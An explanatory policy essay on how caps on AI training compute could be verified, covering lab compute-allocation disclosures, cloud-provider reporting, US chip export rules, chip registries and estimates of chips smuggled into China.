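The classification of jobs is the least precise part of these reports. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely, and they count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, avoided some of this difficulty. It suggested minimum shares of compute instead, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, with auditors working inside the companies. The companies would have to publish nearly all code and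 results from the safety share. Auditors would then not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from capabilities work that it had to publish.

Some of this reporting already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and says it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic says it chose this measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The figures so far cover only one week, in which safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute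 in July* (2026).

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, draws on Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. Downing reports that research and development took most of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third. A company that makes false statements in such a filing can be liable under securities law. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to start in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that executives could still deceive the auditor and that staff could hide work from their own leadership, but they think a chief executive who has to answer for the figures would want to check them first.

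### How accurate, and to what effect

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify an actual slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under such a limit. No auditor has tried this, so the figure is more a design target than a finding.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what the auditor is trying to verify. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports spending 15% on capabilities research might really be spending 21%. That is tolerable if the alternative is 66%. But under a cap on single runs, an audit with the same error could miss several forbidden models. A company with 100,000 H100s does about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, at the useful speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Six per cent of that is about 7×10²⁴ FLOP, enough for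 seven runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴.

The 15% figure comes from the group's own proposal for a limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. By this they mean a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce more capable systems. They call the estimate rough, say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, and name MIRI's international agreement as one of two possible plans.

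### A share of compute is different from a cap on one run

A limit on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research restricts that research as a whole, but not the size of any one model. A company with a million H100s and a 15% limit could still use 150,000 of them for a single training run and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven weeks. If it doubled its number of chips, it could double its capabilities research without breaking the limit.

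A cap on each training run has the opposite gap. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP and there were no other rule, the same million chips could complete a permitted run every 17 minutes, or more than 30,000 a year. The company couldn't legally train a large model, but it could test a great many ideas for training better small ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers this a serious flaw in plans that only delay training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them at scale, creating what he calls a "software overhang". Capabilities could jump when the authority finally approved a large run, and a rival might steal the unused methods before then. A permanent cap would avoid that jump because no large run would be approved, but the better algorithms would still gradually make models below the cap more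 capable.

The two kinds of limit also need different records. An auditor has to know what each job was for to enforce a share, and which weights it started from to enforce a per-model cap. Dean and Larsen's log covers every job, but its research entries have no separate field for starting weights, so an authority enforcing a per-model cap would have to add one.

### When the developers are few, large and known

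The case for relying on reports is strongest if only a few companies can break the cap. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the properties that make compute promising to verify. If the possible violators are known, the argument goes, an authority can require reports from each of them, send in auditors and skip the search for hidden facilities.

False reports are easier to detect at a large company, because it has accountants, investors and many employees who might notice them, and because it spends sums that are hard to conceal. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

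But auditors can only detect a run from the accounts if it is expensive enough. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP that costs a million dollars takes about a ten-thousandth of what Anthropic spent in that quarter, so no accountant would notice it. At the same price per operation, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost around a billion dollars, a tenth of the quarter's total. An auditor could reasonably expect to find that spending, but couldn't tell from the accounts alone whether it had paid for one run or thousands of experiments.

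In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the company's S-1 the first largely audited look into the finances of a leading AI company, but criticise it for omitting the contracts for computing power and what Anthropic pays each of its cloud suppliers. An outsider would want these records to compare what suppliers sold with what the company says it used.

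Penalties would have to grow with the companies. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, which amounts to California's maximum fine of $1 million about every quarter of an hour. The EU's approach of basing fines on a percentage of turnover would suit a cap much better, since a company considering a forbidden training run will compare the fine with what the model might earn.

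The assumption that there are few developers also depends on the level of the cap. It is plausible at 10²⁷ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ a great many companies, universities and government agencies could afford a training run, and dozens of existing models already exceed that level. A revenue test like the one the American states use would miss some of the most worrying candidates, including a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Reporting rules would be even less effective against a government's own secret project, because the government that should punish a false declaration would be the one making it.

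An auditor can also know who the developers are without knowing about all their chips. Lifland distinguishes between verifying that the computation an auditor can see matches the company's account and verifying that there is no computation the auditor can't see. Reports backed by good audits can provide much of the first kind of verification, at least for companies that answer to a functioning court. For the second, the auditor needs an inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, from a source other than the company.

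## Reports by cloud providers

Many AI developers rent some or all of their chips from cloud providers, which can give auditors the independent record they need for those chips. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long. If a developer understates a training run in its own declaration, an auditor could detect this by comparing the declaration with the provider's invoice.

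Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks look out for illicit payments. Providers would help protect models from theft, record how much computation each customer uses, verify what customers declare, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Cutting off a customer is easier when chips are accessed through the cloud than after they have been sold. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that an exporter controls a chip's first destination but has no direct control over its resale, whereas a cloud provider can restrict access by country.

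A cloud provider can do most of this reporting without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think a provider can use billing records and basic technical data to work out how much computation a customer used, and probably whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one. The provider cannot tell from these records what data the model learned from. It also cannot tell which weights a run started from, so the records are not enough to enforce a per-model cap.

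### From chip-hours to FLOP

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. The invoice shows 720,000 chip-hours, or 2.59×10⁶ seconds on each chip. If the chips were active throughout, ran 16-bit arithmetic and reached 40% utilisation, the provider's estimate would be:

1,000 chips × 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2.59×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.03×10²⁴ FLOP

That is just over a cap of 10²⁴. But the provider knows only the number of chips, their peak speeds and the rental period, so it has to assume the 40% and the 16-bit arithmetic.

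| Utilisation | Total if 16-bit | Total if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7×10²³ FLOP | 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP |

Uncertainty about utilisation alone makes the 16-bit estimate range from 23% below the cap to 28% above it. The customer may also have paid for chips that sat idle, and five idle days would lower every figure by a sixth. The total also doesn't show whether the customer did one run or fifty small ones. An invoice like this gives an authority a reason to ask for the customer's logs, but it doesn't prove a violation.

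Chip-hours are more useful for setting an upper limit on a customer's compute. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic continuously at peak speed would perform about 7.1×10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A customer with fewer than 140,000 chip-hours, which is sixteen chips for a year, therefore cannot have reached 10²⁴ FLOP on that provider's H100s. For a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the equivalent figure would be 140 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for a year, and very few customers would exceed it. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold.

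### What the law has asked of providers

The first of Executive Order 14110's cloud provisions required anyone with a cluster that had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and internal networking above 100 gigabits per second to report its existence, location and computing power. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed at their 8-bit peak, or 100,000 at their 16-bit peak. A cluster of just under 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours, so this requirement would have helped enforce only a much higher cap.

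The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, identified its ultimate owner, and made sure that foreign resellers did the same. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the proposal appears to have stalled. The identification requirements also rested on a January 2021 order against malicious cyber activity, which the revocation left in place.

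Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers' reports to also cover domestic customers who train frontier models. A cap would require this, because an American company can exceed it as easily as a foreign one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located abroad even when shipping the same chips to China required a licence.

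BIS first narrowed the gap for some licensed exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain chip-export licences to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent companies are there. The company that receives the chips must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the seller of an advanced chip now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under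 a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies to later resales and changes of use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit operations, which have twice the bits but run at half the speed. This avoids the ambiguity in the executive order's threshold.

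The rule requires data centre operators to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Operators also have to know how much computing power they supply to the listed companies, and must combine the totals for facilities that are linked to work as a unit. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

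The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US-based companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt.

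| Rule | What triggers it | What the provider must know | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second | The size of its own cluster | Existence, location and computing power |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 (not finalised by the revocation) | A foreign customer of an American provider | The customer's identity and owners | Reports of foreign customers training highly capable models |
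| January 2026 export rule | An application for certain chip-export licences | Who uses the chips remotely | A list of remote users tied to eight named places |
| November 2026 rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies tied to China, Macau or other embargoed countries | Customers' headquarters and owners, and the computing power supplied to them | Licence applications; monthly reports on exempt sales to the five countries |

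The November rule has already had some effect. According to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), lenders increasingly want data-centre companies in Southeast Asia to prove that they hold American export licences before drawing on loans to buy chips. Companies that need loans to build data centres therefore have a good reason to know their customers.

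Still, the rule would need large changes to support a cap. It limits the speed of the chips a customer can use, not the total computation. A data centre could supply 750 H100s to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, and the company could use them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, though reaching 10²⁷ would take 42 years. The rule also depends on nationality, so it doesn't limit American or European customers.

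### Compute provisioning audits

None of these rules would have given an authority a running total of each customer's computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a way to produce one, called compute provisioning audits. The audits are intended for a condition that might be placed in the future on foreign cloud providers that buy American chips, such as a maximum amount of FLOP they may sell to non-US customers.

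1. The provider gathers its billing records and the logs that show which customer had which chips, with measurements of utilisation or power use where it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula used above. If it has no measured utilisation, it applies a default figure or estimates the computation from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the sum against the total chip-hours it billed.
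4. It reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, with supporting records.

If the regulator set the default utilisation figure at 30%, it would record the customer in the example as well under the cap, but at 50% it would record a violation. The safest choice for enforcing a cap is a high default that the customer can lower by providing measurements, because this gives the customer a reason to provide them.

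Two reports a year are too few to enforce a low cap. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 12 days, so the report could arrive more than five months after the model was finished. An authority would need warnings during the run, which providers could send because they already meter usage continuously.

Avellar and Grunewald think that the US could implement such audits within about a year. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could still evade them, and say that they based this rating on judgement, not testing. They also doubt that BIS has the staff and technology for much more work, even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for 2027. They would rather rely on private auditors, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

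### One run, six providers

A provider can add up only the compute it supplied itself. Suppose the company in the example rents its 1,000 H100s from six providers in turn, for five days each. At the end of each rental, it saves the model's weights and the state of the training program, copies them to the next provider and continues training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these files total one to two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour.

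Each provider bills 120,000 chip-hours, below the 140,000 threshold, and can truthfully report that its chips did not perform 10²⁴ FLOP for this customer. Together, the providers' chips performed about 1.03×10²⁴ FLOP. Because only one site works on the model at a time, the company also avoids the technical difficulty of training across many sites at once.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform on which providers share information about customers, modelled on the way American banks exchange information about suspected fraud. Each provider could instead report to the authority, which would add up the totals. Reporting to the authority seems better for a cap, since providers compete with each other and customers won't want their suppliers' rivals to know how much they are training.

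To catch a training run split among twenty providers, the authority would need reports on every customer that uses at least about 7,000 chip-hours, equivalent to ten chips running for a month. Many universities and small companies use that much. The authority would also need reports from every country with large data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that without wide international adoption, AI work could move to places with less oversight.

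### Shell companies and resellers

Adding up reports works only if the same customer appears under the same name in every report. A company that wants to split a training run can set up several subsidiaries or pay other firms to rent the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters make stricter checks in high-risk cases. Exporters would collect the customer's registration number, its parent companies and shareholders, the names of its directors, the intended use and the location of the chips, and then screen these against sanctions and export blacklists. Cloud providers could do much the same. The screening software relies on company records, which can be out of date or missing. Checking whether a customer's line of business fits its use of computation is even weaker. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company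 with a plausible business.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL, in the Malaysian state of Johor. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) identifies Speedmatrix as a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If the report is right, YTL could have known who its tenant was without knowing who was using the chips.

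In November 2026 BIS put Speedmatrix and six other firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Malaysia said it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to serve them. A blacklist only works against companies the authority already knows about, and registering a new one is cheap. A more durable rule would treat every reseller of computing time as a provider, with the same duty to identify customers and report their use, at each level of resale down to the company that runs the workload.

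### The comparison with banks

Banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people make several smaller deposits to avoid a report, which is called structuring. Banks must add up a customer's cash deposits within a day and report suspicious patterns, and structuring is itself a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A compute law could likewise make it illegal to divide a training run among providers to avoid a report. A prosecutor then wouldn't have to prove that the total exceeded the cap.

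*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also cites banks' suspicious activity reports as a precedent, though for detecting purchases of AI hardware. It describes a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. It names shell corporations as a way to evade such reports, so the two systems share that weakness.

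Splitting work among cloud providers is also much weaker evidence of guilt than splitting cash deposits. Few honest people repeatedly deposit $9,900 in cash, but an honest AI company may well use several providers because one has no free chips or another is cheaper. Late reports are also less useful than in banking. Investigators can seize stolen money months later, but by then the developer of a forbidden model may have copied the weights to places nobody can find.

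The most serious difference is that a developer with enough chips of its own never needs a cloud provider, whereas criminals usually need the banking system at some point because large amounts of cash are hard to spend.

### Developers that own their data centres

Some of the companies most able to break a cap are their own cloud providers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other developers have close partnerships with cloud companies that may depend on their business. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to providers inside AI firms, so that a company can't escape them by classifying its usage as internal. But the provider's report and the developer's declaration would then come from the same company.

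An auditor could still ask such a company for a full log of its chip-hours, like the one Dean and Larsen propose. In this log, as in the company's accounts, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to find than one of 10²⁴. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the smaller run takes only 0.06% of half a year's chip-hours, few enough to hide among the hours reported for idle and broken chips.

This check also works only if the auditor knows about all 100,000 chips. No outside provider has billed for them, so the auditor has to learn about them from whoever made or sold them.

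## Chip registries and sales records

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. It would give regulators enforcing a compute cap an independent inventory for checking reports from developers and cloud providers. If a registry lists 100,000 H100s under a company's name, the company has to account for the hours of all 100,000 in its logs.

Each registry entry needs a serial number, so that an owner can't show the same chip to inspectors at two sites. It also needs the chip's type, holder, location and connections to other chips, since these determine what a group of chips could train. Holders have to send a transfer notice before a chip moves, so that the authority can match the sender's entry with the receiver's. They also have to prove they destroyed a chip before the authority removes it from the registry. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as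 broken and keep using them.

### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC makes the logic circuits on silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins the two in a single package, in a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates how much logic wafer, packaging and memory supply the leading chip designers use each quarter. An authority with access to the factories' records could check the number of chips declared against these inputs, because no AI chip of this kind works without its memory. If the factories received memory for a million chips and declared 900,000, they would have to show 100,000 chips' worth of scrap or unused stock.

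Chips become harder to track once Nvidia sells them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, final customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but they usually sell through resellers, which are mostly small firms spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders know who bought from them, but after a resale, the next owner's name may exist only in the reseller's files.

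Exports create a second set of records. Before the goods leave the United States, the exporter files the details electronically, and both BIS and the customs service can see them. The carrier has a waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse at the other end should have a receipt. These documents can show that a shipment reached its first licensed buyer, but not whether the chips are still there a year later. BIS's figures are running totals of what companies have shipped. American export rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, but data centres approved under BIS's "Validated End User" programme must keep them and report twice a year.

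The law also gives sellers little reason to track chips through later sales. Nvidia and the server builders are liable when a reseller diverts chips only if they have "knowledge" of it, although they can't ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American investigators may need another government's help to get their records. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

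Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of exported chips through all their documents. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure companies, and would use it mainly to check direct sales by American firms and their subsidiaries. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it changes hands. This recommendation is part of a plan for electronic location checks.

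### New chips and old chips

Chips are much easier to register at the factory than after several sales. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and think that only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company matches the scale of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines.

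The draft treaty would use this concentration to track every new chip from fabrication to installation. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would require American and Chinese consent, because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips, however, are small and their abilities are harder to judge from the outside, although current ones have unusually large amounts of fast memory.

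China's own supply chain is the main exception to this concentration. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its main constraint is memory, some of which it has stockpiled from abroad or obtained from smugglers. Inspectors could count Huawei's output only with China's cooperation.

To find chips that have already left the factory, an authority has to trace them through several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting these records from chipmakers, distributors and server builders. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. For a government searching its own territory, they rate the records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or fewer.

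Scher and colleagues argue that a registry should cover existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock keeps growing at that rate, the chips that exist when a registry opens will make up 40% of the world's capacity after one year and 16% after two. But their owners will still be able to train the same models with them.

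Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating chips once, either through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitoring them continuously. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and could split a training run between them. The method depends heavily on the completeness of the first count, because chips that haven't been found can't be monitored.

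### The register in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for such a count. It covers any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity if the chips are in the same place, work on the same job, or have connections between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building.

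Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission.

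Governments could consolidate chips into monitored sites without owning them. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure them. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would usually have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could offer subsidised electricity and buy chips, paying less for broken ones. The American government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation.

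The accompanying timetable starts with the largest sites:

| Clusters above | Authorities find and monitor them by | Time for one such cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This order makes sense because a few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips and could break the cap soonest. However, the last row conflicts with the treaty, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16. A state that searched honestly but missed some small clusters would be in breach for more than a year, and other parties would have trouble telling its mistake from deliberate concealment.

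The draft also leaves small groups of chips out of the register. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it because they expect few to remain unaccounted for outside the covered clusters. This is a serious gap for such a low cap, because someone who secretly combined two exempt groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

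### How complete a register could be today

The closest public substitute for a register is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity each large company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, but these figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

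Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share is about 14 million of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a named owner. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 3.36 million belong partly to known companies of modest size and partly to unidentified owners.

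Epoch AI estimated total chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, then used similar evidence to divide the total among owners. It had no list of serial numbers with which to trace individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The data cover five chip designers, don't subtract retired chips, and may count a chip as sold when it reaches a server builder.

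The remainder is sensitive to bookkeeping errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The error was about as large as this bound. The bound also assumes that no known owner is hiding chips, which ownership data can't establish because they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

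A registry would need to record each chip's owner, location and user separately, because a country's share of computing capacity can vary a lot depending on which is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, excluding smuggled chips. Using customs data, it estimates that about 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This is about 14% of the world total and includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

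All of these totals are out of date. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5 times during 2026, it would reach about 50 million by the end of the year.

A government that could demand sales records and serial numbers would do much better than researchers working from public sources. It could probably register the five largest owners' chips quickly, since it knows who they are and they already keep inventories. Registering the several million H100-equivalents held by smaller owners would take much longer.

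### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls test how reliable sales records are when buyers have a reason to falsify them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the supply chain outside China. Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second starts with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips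 a year), then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

The dealer method builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

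| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Scher and colleagues | Until 2025 | None | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |

Because these estimates are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from CNAS. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, most likely about a quarter.

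Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and the indictment explicitly traces $510 million of that to China. In the other, according to the press reports that Epoch AI used, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

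A registry would let an authority compare every owner's imports with a count of chips on site. Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips by searching six months of government records and trade data. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

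These discrepancies show that ordinary paperwork can expose large-scale smuggling, but often too late to stop a forbidden training run.

Smuggled chips might not stay hidden under a treaty that included China. Selling them is legal there, so many owners would have no particular reason to conceal them. But a cap would give new groups a reason to hide chips, including American companies that currently have nothing to gain from doing so.

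### What a missing one per cent could do

Suppose a registry covered 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents and someone gathered the rest in one place. At the useful speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, running for the 90 days between two updates of the register, they could perform:

202,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.8×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP

This exceeds every cap proposed so far. The cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half, and 10²⁷ in about two months. A 99% complete registry would be hard to achieve, and it could still miss a violation of even the most permissive cap.

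Far fewer missing chips would be enough to break a lower one:

| Cap | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of 20.2 million | H100-equivalents needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 0.6% | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 0.006% | 320 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 0.0006% | 32 |

As the world's stock of chips grows, these fixed numbers become smaller shares of it. In a stock of 50 million, 130,000 chips would be about 0.25%. A registry would therefore have to become more accurate every year just to keep the number of missing chips constant.

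An authority can pick random serial numbers from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips, but detecting a small diversion takes many requests. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making owners return randomly chosen chips at short notice, and rate the method as highly effective. If an owner of 100,000 chips has diverted 1,000, about 300 random requests give a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If the owner has diverted only 130, the same chance takes about 2,300 requests, or about 23,000 if the owner has a million chips. Random checks also can't find chips that were never registered, and they can't catch an owner who moves a chip's serial-number label to a dummy server unless someone tests the hardware.

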